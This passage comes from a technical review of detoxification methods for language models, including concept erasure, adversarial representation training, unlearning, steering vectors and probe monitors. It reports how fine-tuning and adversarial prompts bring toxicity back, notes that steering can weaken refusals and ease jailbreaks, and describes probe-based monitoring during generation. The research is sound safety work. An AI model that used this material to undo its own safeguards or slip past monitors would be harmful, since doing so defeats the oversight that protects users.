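| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became clearly more toxic, while Llama-2 showed no credible change. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B ended up about as toxic as their base versions, which is what we would expect if training on Dolly had simply undone the instruction tuning. Gemma-2B ended up much more toxic than its base version, so something else must have contributed.

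Hawkins and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so their results show that low toxicity can be fragile but not whether a surviving signal is the reason. The extra training might instead have made the models less likely to refuse. Two models that other developers had modified to refuse less give conflicting evidence for this explanation. The Llama-2 variant wrote toxic text on 10% of the prompts, up from 6.3%, while the Gemma-2-2B variant did so on 0.8%, up from 0.6%.

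Unrelated training can reverse an edit because the same weights serve many purposes. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied this in small networks that had learned logical clauses. After one clause was erased, fine-tuning on other clauses partly restored it, and nearly all of the measured recovery came from the weights moving back along the direction of the erasure. This kind of recovery doesn't depend on whether a probe could still decode the content after the erasure.

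### What it means to erase a linear signal

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a linear probe has nothing to find. Let $h$ be a hidden state and $y$ its label, 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. The hidden states linearly guard the label if no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess:

$$\inf_{w,\,b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot h+b,\;y)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(b,\;y)\big]$$

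This has to hold for every loss $\ell$ that is convex in the probe's score, which includes the logistic loss that researchers normally use. The theorem states that hidden states linearly guard the label if and only if the two classes have the same mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid y=1] = \mathbb{E}[h\mid y=0]$$

One half of the proof takes a single line. Write $\mu_y$ for the mean of class $y$ and $\mu$ for the overall mean. The average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

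$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot h+b,\,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot \mu_y+b,\,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot \mu+b,\,y)\big]$$

The equality holds because both class means equal $\mu$. The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every text the same score, so no choice of $w$ can achieve a lower loss than a constant score.

The other half starts from the best constant guess, which is the share $p$ of toxic texts. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to $w$ at that point is $p(1-p)(\mu_0-\mu_1)$. If the means differ, this gradient is nonzero, so a probe can lower its loss by moving $w$ slightly towards $\mu_1-\mu_0$.

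LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the hidden states, assumed invertible here, the formula for two classes is

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2}\,u\,u^\top\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu), \qquad u = \frac{\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_1-\mu_0)\rVert}$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions. LEACE then finds the part of each rescaled state that lies along the difference between the class means, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. Removing one direction is enough for a two-way label. Amnesic probing can need to remove dozens, because it removes the directions of fitted probes, and this doesn't necessarily make the class means equal.

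The guarantee covers only the texts used to fit the eraser, so a probe may still do better than a constant guess on new texts. It also applies to a probe's loss, not its ranking of texts, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose some direction gives four toxic texts the scores −3, 1, 1 and 1 and four harmless texts a score of 0 each. Both groups average 0, yet the toxic text ranks higher in 12 of the 16 toxic–harmless pairs, an AUC of 0.75. A logistic regression fitted to the optimum would not find this direction, because its best solution on these texts is a constant.

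Nonlinear probes can also succeed where linear ones fail. If toxic texts score −2 and 2 and harmless ones −1 and 1, both groups have a mean of zero, but distance from zero separates them. *MANCE* (2026) therefore follows LEACE with a step that removes the largest differences in variance. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn such differences back into a linear signal. Belrose and colleagues address this by applying LEACE at each layer in turn, but they tested this on parts of speech, not toxicity.

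A further gap appears when toxicity goes together with some other property, such as the presence of a swear word. In this example, one coordinate remains after erasure:

| | Toxic texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| With a swear word | 0, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Without a swear word | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

Toxic and harmless texts both average 0.5, so the condition for linear erasure holds. But among texts with a swear word, and also among texts without one, every toxic text scores above every harmless one. He and colleagues prove that when two labels are associated, no edit can equalize the means both overall and within each group unless it removes all linear information about the grouping label. In their tests on image embeddings, LEACE left information readable within groups in all four models. A detoxified language model could likewise pass an ordinary probe test and still encode whether someone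 is using a slur or quoting it.

LEACE also does not change the model's weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the eraser. Detoxification meant to survive further fine-tuning has to change the weights.

### How REPO trains against a discriminator

REPO uses the same kind of data as DPO, a prompt with a harmless and a toxic continuation, and Sepahvand and colleagues took the pairs that Lee and colleagues had made from Wikipedia sentences. Each training step has five parts:

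1. The model reads the prompt with the harmless continuation, and separately the prompt with the toxic one.
2. A small neural network, the discriminator, takes the hidden state of each token after the last transformer block and estimates the probability that it comes from the toxic version.
3. The discriminator's weights change so that it tells the two versions apart better.
4. The language model's weights change in the opposite direction, so that the discriminator does worse. A gradient reversal layer does this by flipping the sign of the gradient that passes from the discriminator into the language model.
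5. An anchor keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to those of the original model.

Let $s^+$ be a prompt with its harmless continuation and $s$ a sequence of either kind, with $d=1$ if it is toxic and $d=0$ if not. The discriminator's estimate at token $t$ is $q_t$. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|s^+|}\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s^+_{\le t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s^+_{\le t})\big)\right]$$

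$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_t \big(d\log q_t + (1-d)\log(1-q_t)\big)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The discriminator minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$, while the language model minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

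where $\alpha$ sets the balance between preserving the model and erasing the signal. If the discriminator can only guess, every $q_t$ is 0.5 and its loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

The last hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, so two continuations with the same final hidden states lead to the same predictions. A model that has begun an insult would then continue as if it had written something harmless. The anchor keeps the harmless hidden states fixed, so the toxic ones have to move.

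The prompt plays no part in this contest because its hidden states are identical in both versions. REPO therefore has no term that directly hides whether a prompt is toxic, but it may do so indirectly, because the same weights process insults in prompts and in replies.

In tests on GPT-2 small, toxicity on the challenge prompts fell from 0.512 to 0.191 with the usual two-layer discriminator and to 0.240 with a linear one, so removing what a linear discriminator can use achieves about 85% of the reduction. Averaging hidden states over several tokens before they reach the discriminator gave a worse balance between toxicity and general performance, probably because averaging dilutes the signal from a single toxic word.

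The comparison includes three other methods besides DPO:

- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the hidden states of unwanted text towards a random vector and keeps those of other text near their old values.
- Circuit breakers push the hidden states of unwanted text away from the directions they had in the original model.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) works on output probabilities, like DPO, but its preference term only makes the rejected replies less likely.

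RMU and circuit breakers change hidden states, but they don't make the hidden states of toxic and harmless text alike. If RMU succeeds, it moves the hidden states of toxic text close to one random vector and leaves those of harmless text where they were. The class means are then far apart, so a new probe should detect toxic text easily.

RMU also seems poorly suited to toxicity. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that an RMU-like objective lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. Their own loss lowered it by 6–24% across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fit a toxicity probe at each of nine layers, and the loss pushes the hidden states of toxic texts to be perpendicular to that layer's probe direction. They use separate probes because the directions at different layers often had a cosine similarity below 0.5.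 This is only modest evidence that the signal rotates from layer to layer, since equally good probes on the same layer can be even less similar.

This loss drives the probe's dot product to zero for toxic texts while a second term keeps harmless texts in place, so it doesn't achieve linear erasure either. If harmless texts average −2 along the probe's direction, even a perfect result leaves toxic texts at 0, where they are easy to separate from harmless ones.

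### Recovery tests on GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B

Sepahvand and colleagues tested each detoxified model in four ways: fine-tuning on a few toxic examples, fine-tuning on harmless examples, adversarial prompts, and an intervention that counteracts detoxification's average effect on the hidden states. The results are average Perspective toxicity scores on the challenge prompts of RealToxicityPrompts.

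GPT-2 medium scored 0.513 before detoxification:

| Method | After detoxification | Toxic fine-tuning | Harmless fine-tuning | Adversarial prompts | Hidden-state intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.347 | 0.335 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 | 0.389 | 0.525 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 | 0.393 | 0.335 |

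Gemma-2B scored 0.486 before detoxification:

| Method | After detoxification | Toxic fine-tuning | Harmless fine-tuning | Adversarial prompts | Hidden-state intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.472 | 0.442 |
| RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.415 |

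REPO has the lowest toxicity in every column for both models. After fine-tuning on toxic examples, GPT-2 lost 29% of the improvement from REPO and 46% of the improvement from DPO. Gemma lost 15% and 25%, respectively. DPO's detoxification of Gemma was thus fairly durable, although DPO has no term for hidden states.

Methods that act on hidden states also produced the worst results. Circuit breakers left GPT-2 more toxic after the toxic fine-tuning (0.678) than it was originally, and RMU did the same to Gemma (0.579). So whether a method acts on representations or on outputs does not predict how long its effect lasts.

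Scores above the original level could also reflect new toxicity learned from the toxic text used for fine-tuning, not just the return of what detoxification had suppressed. The test can't separate the two because it doesn't include the original model after the same fine-tuning. If GPT-2 would have reached 0.68 without detoxification, circuit breakers failed completely and REPO's 0.294 is impressive. But if GPT-2 would have stayed near its original 0.51, circuit breakers made the model more susceptible to toxic fine-tuning.

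For Gemma with DPO, the results of fine-tuning on toxic text and on harmless text are identical, both on these prompts and on a second set, so one may be a copying error. If both are correct, harmless text weakened DPO's effect on Gemma as much as toxic text did.

The hidden-state intervention helps test for erasure because it leaves the weights unchanged. On GPT-2 it raised toxicity by 0.102 for REPO, reversing a third of REPO's improvement, and by 0.091 for DPO. The detoxified GPT-2 could therefore still produce more toxic text without any retraining. On Gemma the intervention had almost no effect on either the REPO or the DPO version.

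### Whether erasure explains the durability

REPO's effect may last longer than DPO's because REPO removed the toxicity signal, but its developers did not measure whether the signal was gone. Neither their main results nor their appendix gives the accuracy of a new probe on a REPO-trained model. They report how far weights, hidden states and neuron activations moved, but hidden states can move a long way while the toxic and non-toxic ones remain just as easy to separate.

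The location of the changes gives some reason to doubt that REPO fully erased the toxicity signal. In the GPT-2 small example that Sepahvand and colleagues plot, REPO changed the hidden states mainly in the deeper layers and at the toxic tokens. If the early layers barely changed, a probe there should work nearly as well as before. The early layers had the strongest toxicity signal in the larger models that Waldis and colleagues examined.

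A simpler explanation for the durability is that REPO moved the weights further. Its learning rate was five times DPO's on both GPT-2 medium and Gemma, and Sepahvand and colleagues cite earlier evidence that unlearned models further from the original resist relearning better. But if a higher learning rate means the weights move further, distance can't fully explain durability, because circuit breakers used a learning rate ten times REPO's on GPT-2 and held up worst against toxic fine-tuning. The right comparison would be a DPO model trained until its weights had moved as far as REPO's. The same question about distance applies to Uppaal and colleagues' projection edit, which removes directions from the weights.

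Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, did fit new probes. Their method, RepNoise, pushes the hidden states of harmful text towards random noise at every layer, makes harmful replies less likely and preserves performance on harmless text. They defended Llama-2-7B-chat in several ways, then fine-tuned each version on toxic continuations at three strengths. The scores are again from Perspective, on highly toxic prompts:

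| Defence | Before fine-tuning | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial loss (RepNoise without the noise) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent (raises the loss on harmful text) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

The model with the adversarial loss looked the safest before fine-tuning but became the most toxic after it, so output scores alone were a poor guide to how well the detoxification would survive fine-tuning. Oddly, training the RepNoise model on toxic text lowered its toxicity from 0.17 to between 0.00 and 0.07. This could happen if its continuations of toxic prompts had become incoherent, because toxicity classifiers score nonsense as harmless.

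The probes used 15,000 examples from a dataset of harmful and harmless questions and answers to predict whether an input was harmful. They were significantly less accurate on an earlier RepNoise model than on the original or on the model with the adversarial loss, and fine-tuning on harmful data did not restore their accuracy. These results are the most direct support for the idea that lower decodability makes harm harder to relearn, but they cover only a few models and concern harmful requests more than insults. RepNoise did not meet the standard for linear erasure because harmful and harmless texts remained separable along one of the two directions in which the hidden states varied most.

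Erasure in the early layers appears to matter most for RepNoise. After fine-tuning on harmful questions, the fully defended model had a harmfulness score of 0.08. The score was 0.10 when Rosati and colleagues froze layers 20 to 31 during the defence, and 0.73 when they froze the first ten layers instead. REPO still does well with its discriminator at the output end of the network, so the effect of depth may differ between methods, or between toxicity and harmful questions.

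Fine-tuning with more data and higher learning rates can still defeat RepNoise, and a defence trained on harmful questions did not protect against fine-tuning on toxic text. The recovery test for REPO used toxic examples from the same artificial dataset as its training, so its resistance to other kinds of abuse is less certain than it appears from the tables.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison for facts, using 398 models that eight methods had trained to forget invented authors. When a model no longer named an author, they checked whether the name was still among the ten tokens ranked highest from its intermediate hidden states. On a scale where 0 is a model never trained on the authors and 1 is the original model, the median score was 0.69. They then fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested whether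 knowledge of the others came back. They also gave the same fine-tuning to a model never trained on any of these authors, a kind of control that the toxicity tests lack.

Models with more internal access needed fewer steps to recover, with a correlation of −0.70. Internal access was more weakly correlated with the share of facts that returned, at 0.35. That correlation fell to 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, for which a developer would most want a warning. The measure also could not predict which facts would return, with an AUC of 0.504. A probe's AUC on a detoxified model might similarly help predict the model's general risk of relapse, but not which insults would come back.

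Training settings mattered as much as the choice of method. After relearning, 69.5% of the forgotten facts returned in RMU models with shallow deletion and none in RMU models with deep deletion, as judged by a separate causal test. Only 2% returned with a version of DPO that teaches models to answer "I don't know", so the effects of training on outputs can last too. *RepSelect* (2026) attributes shallow forgetting to edits along directions that unwanted and ordinary text share, which later fine-tuning easily reverses. When the edits were confined to other directions, the drop in answer probability that remained after relearning was 4 to 40 times larger than with the strongest alternatives. These results concern facts, and RMU-like training failed on toxicity, so they may not apply to toxicity unchanged.

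Song and colleagues also trained models to lower the internal access score. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after relearning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%, so the lower score did not mean the facts were harder to relearn. REPO also trains against a measure of what the hidden states contain, so a discriminator that performs at chance would not prove that the signal is gone. In the harmful-content experiments, new probes still worked well even though researchers had kept refitting the probe during training. The equivalent check for REPO is to fit new probes at every layer after training, on toxic text from outside the training pairs.

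## Using the retained signal to steer and monitor

The evidence for erasing the toxicity signal is thin, so developers could instead keep the signal and use it. A model that represents toxicity well can recognize an insult and answer it calmly, a probe can flag abuse as the model generates text, and a developer can steer the hidden states away from abuse along a known direction. Waldis and colleagues found that less toxic models encode more about the toxicity of their input, which is consistent with the first benefit but is only a correlation. Steering and monitoring need separate tests, because a probe that reads the signal accurately may not be effective at changing it.

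### Subtracting a toxicity direction

The simplest form of steering subtracts the same vector from every hidden state at some layer:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is a toxicity direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. Researchers usually take the direction from a linear probe or from the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of toxic texts minus that of harmless ones.

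Ignoring normalization, the subtraction at the last layer multiplies the weight of each token $w$ in the next-token formula by $\exp(-\alpha\,u_w\cdot\hat v)$. Suppose $u_w\cdot\hat v$ is 1.5 for an insult, 0.1 for "the" and −0.5 for an unrelated word. With $\alpha = 2$, the insult keeps 5% of its weight, "the" keeps 82%, and the unrelated word's weight is multiplied by 2.7. Doubling $\alpha$ squares each factor, so the insult keeps 0.25% of its weight and the unrelated word's weight is multiplied by 7.4. Stronger steering therefore removes more abuse but also distorts the choice between ordinary words more.

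One way to limit the damage is to steer only a few parts of the network. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, change the outputs of selected attention heads and leave the rest alone. If $z$ is a head's output, then

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

where $v$ is the average difference between the head's outputs on harmless and toxic versions of the same sentence, and $\sigma$ measures how much those outputs normally vary.

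An older method, inference-time intervention, picks the heads whose linear probes are most accurate. CausalDetox instead estimates each head's probability of necessity and sufficiency, the chance that a text would be toxic with a given feature and harmless without it:

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y_{Z=1} = 1,\; Y_{Z=0} = 0\big)$$

$Y_{Z=1}$ is the toxicity label the text would have if the feature $Z$ were present, and $Y_{Z=0}$ is the label if it were absent. Nobody can observe both labels for one text, so the team computes a lower bound from ordinary data. A linear model predicts toxicity from the head's output and from a 32-number summary of what all the heads have in common, such as the topic. Heads whose output changes the prediction most get the highest scores. These scores can be read as causal only if the summary captures every shared influence, and the team does not claim to have identified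 the model's full causal structure.

CausalDetox did better than choosing heads by probe accuracy in all 12 combinations of four instruction-tuned models and three datasets. The gap was largest for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, where the Detoxify score was 0.456 without steering, 0.435 with the accuracy-based heads and 0.381 with CausalDetox. That gap is 5.34 points on a 100-point scale, or about 12% of the accuracy-based score, though the abstract describes it as 5.34%. Two people also rated 60 replies from Llama-3-8B. The toxic share fell from 0.240 to 0.203 with the accuracy-based heads and to 0.184 with CausalDetox, a difference of about one reply between the two methods.

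The tests of strength on Llama-3-8B show the price of pushing harder:

| Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 13.3 | 1.28 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.298 | 14.5 | 1.24 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The last row shows almost no toxicity, but the text scored poorly on fluency, which a language model graded on a three-point scale. Mistral-7B tolerated less steering. With 18 heads, raising the strength from 2 to 5 increased its perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8, so a setting that works for one model can badly degrade another.

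Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the selected heads to predict toxicity better. On texts derived from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, training 18 heads lowered Llama-3-8B's toxicity from 0.250 to 0.220 without steering. Steering 36 trained heads lowered it to 0.169, compared with 0.183 for 36 untrained heads. The team describes this training as unlearning, but its objective strengthens the toxicity signal in those heads, so it is a rare direct test of whether a clearer signal helps. Both gains from training are smaller than the standard deviation of the original score, 0.034.

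Another option is to steer every head but vary the strength. *DeStein* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each head's steering strength by one plus the accuracy of its toxicity probe. A head whose probe performs at chance gets a factor of 1.5 and a head with a perfect probe gets 2, so differences in probe accuracy increase the strength by at most a third. On GPT-2 Large, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.557 to 0.203, and the perplexity of the generated text rose from 27 to 38. In the same comparison, DExperts reached a toxicity of 0.270 with a perplexity of 74.

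*Breaking Bad Tokens* found that steering against a toxic feature reduces toxicity more than deleting it. In its plots, deletion reduced toxicity by about 0.11 for GPT-2 and 0.05 for Gemma-2-2B, less than constant steering did. The steered Gemma could still answer questions about toxic concepts, except those about particular words that the steering had disturbed.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

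Fixed steering also changes harmless text. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, avoid this by using a probe's threshold to decide which tokens to change. Let $\rho = \hat v\cdot h$ be a token's position along the toxicity direction and $m$ the threshold. Tokens with $\rho \le m$ stay as they are. For the rest, the team tested two corrections:

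$$h' = h - (\rho - s)\,\hat v \quad\text{(target)}, \qquad h' = h - 2\alpha(\rho - m)\,\hat v \quad\text{(mirror)}$$

The first moves every toxic token to a position $s$ typical of harmless text. The second reflects the token across the threshold, so tokens furthest past the threshold move the most. With $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, a token at 3 moves to −1, while a token at 1.2 moves only to 0.8. *LiSeCo* (2024) similarly intervenes only when a probe places the hidden state in a forbidden region.

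The experiment used two models that had already gone through alignment training, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. A system prompt told them to insult the people a user mentioned, and the steering had to counteract it on 42 test prompts. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (toxic) to 100:

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system prompt | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Abusive system prompt | 19.6 | 20.8 |
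| Abusive prompt, fixed steering | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Abusive prompt, target correction | 83.1 | 92.0 |
| Abusive prompt, mirror correction | 79.0 | 93.3 |

On Llama, fixed steering scored best on toxicity and by far the worst on usefulness. The team measured usefulness by comparing the steered model with the unsteered one on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following in which a win rate of 0.5 means no loss. Fixed steering had a win rate of 0.06 at the strength used in the table, while the target and mirror corrections stayed between 0.44 and 0.53 at every strength. With fixed steering, replies to the toxicity prompts still scored 90.5 for coherence, so a fluency check alone would have missed the damage. The comparison is slightly uneven because the team measured usefulness at layer 29 and toxicity at layer 26.

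The mirror correction changes only the toxic tokens and moves them in among the harmless ones, so a monitor that uses the same direction has to read it before the correction. Subtracting a constant avoids this problem because it leaves toxic and harmless texts as far apart as before.

Steering can also weaken a model's refusals, which tests of fluency and general usefulness don't measure. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reviews evidence that even vectors built for harmless purposes can do this and make the model easier to jailbreak. The effect tends to be worse the closer a vector lies to the direction that controls refusal. A toxicity vector could plausibly have this problem, so its developers should test whether the steered model complies with dangerous requests, as well as whether it is rude.

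### A direction for each kind of toxicity

A probe trained on all toxic comments together mostly learns the common kinds. The Jigsaw comments that many studies use include 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) therefore train a separate vector for each of these four categories and a fifth for toxic comments that belong to none of them.

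At each step of generation, their method works as follows:

1. Average the last layer's hidden states, taken just before the feed-forward block, over all tokens so far.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and each of the five vectors.
3. Pick the vector with the highest similarity, or none if even the highest is negative.
4. Subtract the chosen vector from the final hidden state of the latest token. The strength depends on how far the subtraction would change the next-token probabilities.

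During training, an extra penalty on the similarity between the vectors keeps them distinct, lowering their average cosine similarity from about 0.36 to 0.25.

Steering with several vectors cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity on the challenge prompts from 0.415 to 0.089, while a single toxicity vector cut it to 0.224. Using several vectors helped most with the rare categories. With a fixed strength, toxicity on prompts that lean towards threats was 0.534 without steering, 0.313 with one vector and 0.148 with several. For obscene prompts, one vector did nearly as well as several (0.236 against 0.213).

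The named categories explain only part of this. When Cho and colleagues removed components one after another, removing the variable strength raised toxicity from 0.089 to 0.140, and removing the similarity penalty changed almost nothing. Removing the fifth, catch-all vector raised toxicity to 0.274, which is worse than with the single vector, evidently because much abuse fits none of the four labels.

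DAPI raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.05%, from 18.77 to 18.78. But Wikipedia text seldom resembles any of the five vectors, so the method rarely intervenes there. When the researchers forced it to intervene even at negative similarities, perplexity rose to 21.9. The small increase is evidence that DAPI leaves ordinary text alone, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the sentences DAPI does change. Human ratings are better evidence of that quality, and on 100 of the challenge prompts, raters found DAPI's continuations about as natural as the unsteered model's.

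DAPI acts after all the layers have run, so a given text's toxicity remains as decodable as before, as it does with DExperts. DAPI relies on this signal because it uses the hidden states to choose a vector.

### Does toxic training data improve the signal?

If steering depends on a clear signal, removing toxic text before training could make a model harder to correct. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) were early to document part of this trade-off, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pre-trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text filtered at several toxicity thresholds. Models trained on more strictly filtered text wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. The model trained with an inverse filter, which removed the roughly 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, identified toxic text best on every dataset. The study measured how well the models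 classified toxic text but did not examine their hidden states.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the next step and examined what happens after detoxification. Their hypothesis concerns entanglement. A network with more features to represent than dimensions to put them in has to let some directions overlap. The team defines a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

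$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a feature direction of length 1. If toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with some harmless feature, subtracting 5 units of toxicity also subtracts 4.5 units of that feature. At a similarity of 0.5, the side effect is 2.5 units.

To see whether rare features are more entangled, they trained tiny transformers with a residual stream of only four numbers. The training text came from three artificial sources, each producing four distinct sequences, which gives 12 features. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than

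$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43$$

The trained networks averaged about 0.8. When one source was rare in the data, its features were more entangled than those of other sources, and adding more text from that source reduced their entanglement towards the average.

The main experiment used OLMo-1B, a small open model. The team kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, until they made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The totals ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, with two training runs for each mixture. They then steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column is the loss on ordinary web text:

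| Pre-training data | Detoxification | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
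| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Before detoxification, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score is less than half the clean model's, at almost the same loss. Even strong steering does not bring the clean model's score down that far.

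The 4chan model's advantage is less clear on RealToxicityPrompts. The same steering strength affects the two models' loss differently, so a fair comparison matches them on loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a toxicity score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gives 13.33 at 2.88, which is practically a tie. The gap on ToxiGen may be large partly because the team fitted the probes to ToxiGen texts.

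DPO provides separate support because it uses no steering vector. It lowered the 4chan model's scores to 27.45 and 13.02 but barely changed the clean model's. The preference data was general rather than aimed at toxicity, so the results might differ with the toxic and harmless pairs that Lee and colleagues made.

Steered toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose at higher percentages, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 26.88 at 15% and 29.34 at 20%.

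The link to a better internal signal is the weakest part of the argument. Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to every attention head, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan text than with none. The 25% model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters more because the steering uses only the best heads. The comparison does not include the 10% model. That model responded best to steering, but the models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving up to 25%, so better detection cannot be the whole explanation. The team measured entanglement only in the toy networks.

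The 4chan models also saw more text overall than the clean model. Training a model on the same amount of polite forum discussion instead would show whether the toxicity of the extra text matters or only its informal style does. A test with adversarial prompts found a difference in the same direction as the main results, but it is inconclusive. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 10% model, a gap of about one and a half standard errors if the samples are independent.

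Later research has mostly tested the idea on other subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from the training data, and the filtered models could still recognize medical questions almost as well as unfiltered ones. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents also made it easier to teach the models to refuse such questions. The study suggests that toxicity may be different because toxic words also occur in harmless contexts and remain familiar after filtering, whereas a model trained without medical text only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

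*Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Filtering training data gave durable protection against unwanted biological knowledge, but earlier studies had not found the same benefit for toxicity. The paper speculates that toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it without training on much abusive text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents its results as agreeing with those from the 4chan models, but its main intervention added documents about AI systems behaving well, which is close to the opposite of adding abuse. Shao and colleagues found with GPT2-XL that filtering can also work for toxicity itself. The OLMo experiment is a good reason to test a filter together with the detoxification that will follow it, but it is not enough to justify adding abuse to the training data of much larger models.

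### Monitoring while the model writes

A monitor applies a probe to each new token's hidden state, which the model has already computed. If the probe's score, or its average over recent tokens, exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply or sends it for review. Wehner and Fritz averaged over the whole reply, so a monitor using their approach would need a running average to stop a reply partway.

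Probes are attractive mainly because they are fast and need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes them as low-compute filters that reuse a model's own features, which avoids running a second language model over the text. For hidden states with 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs billions.

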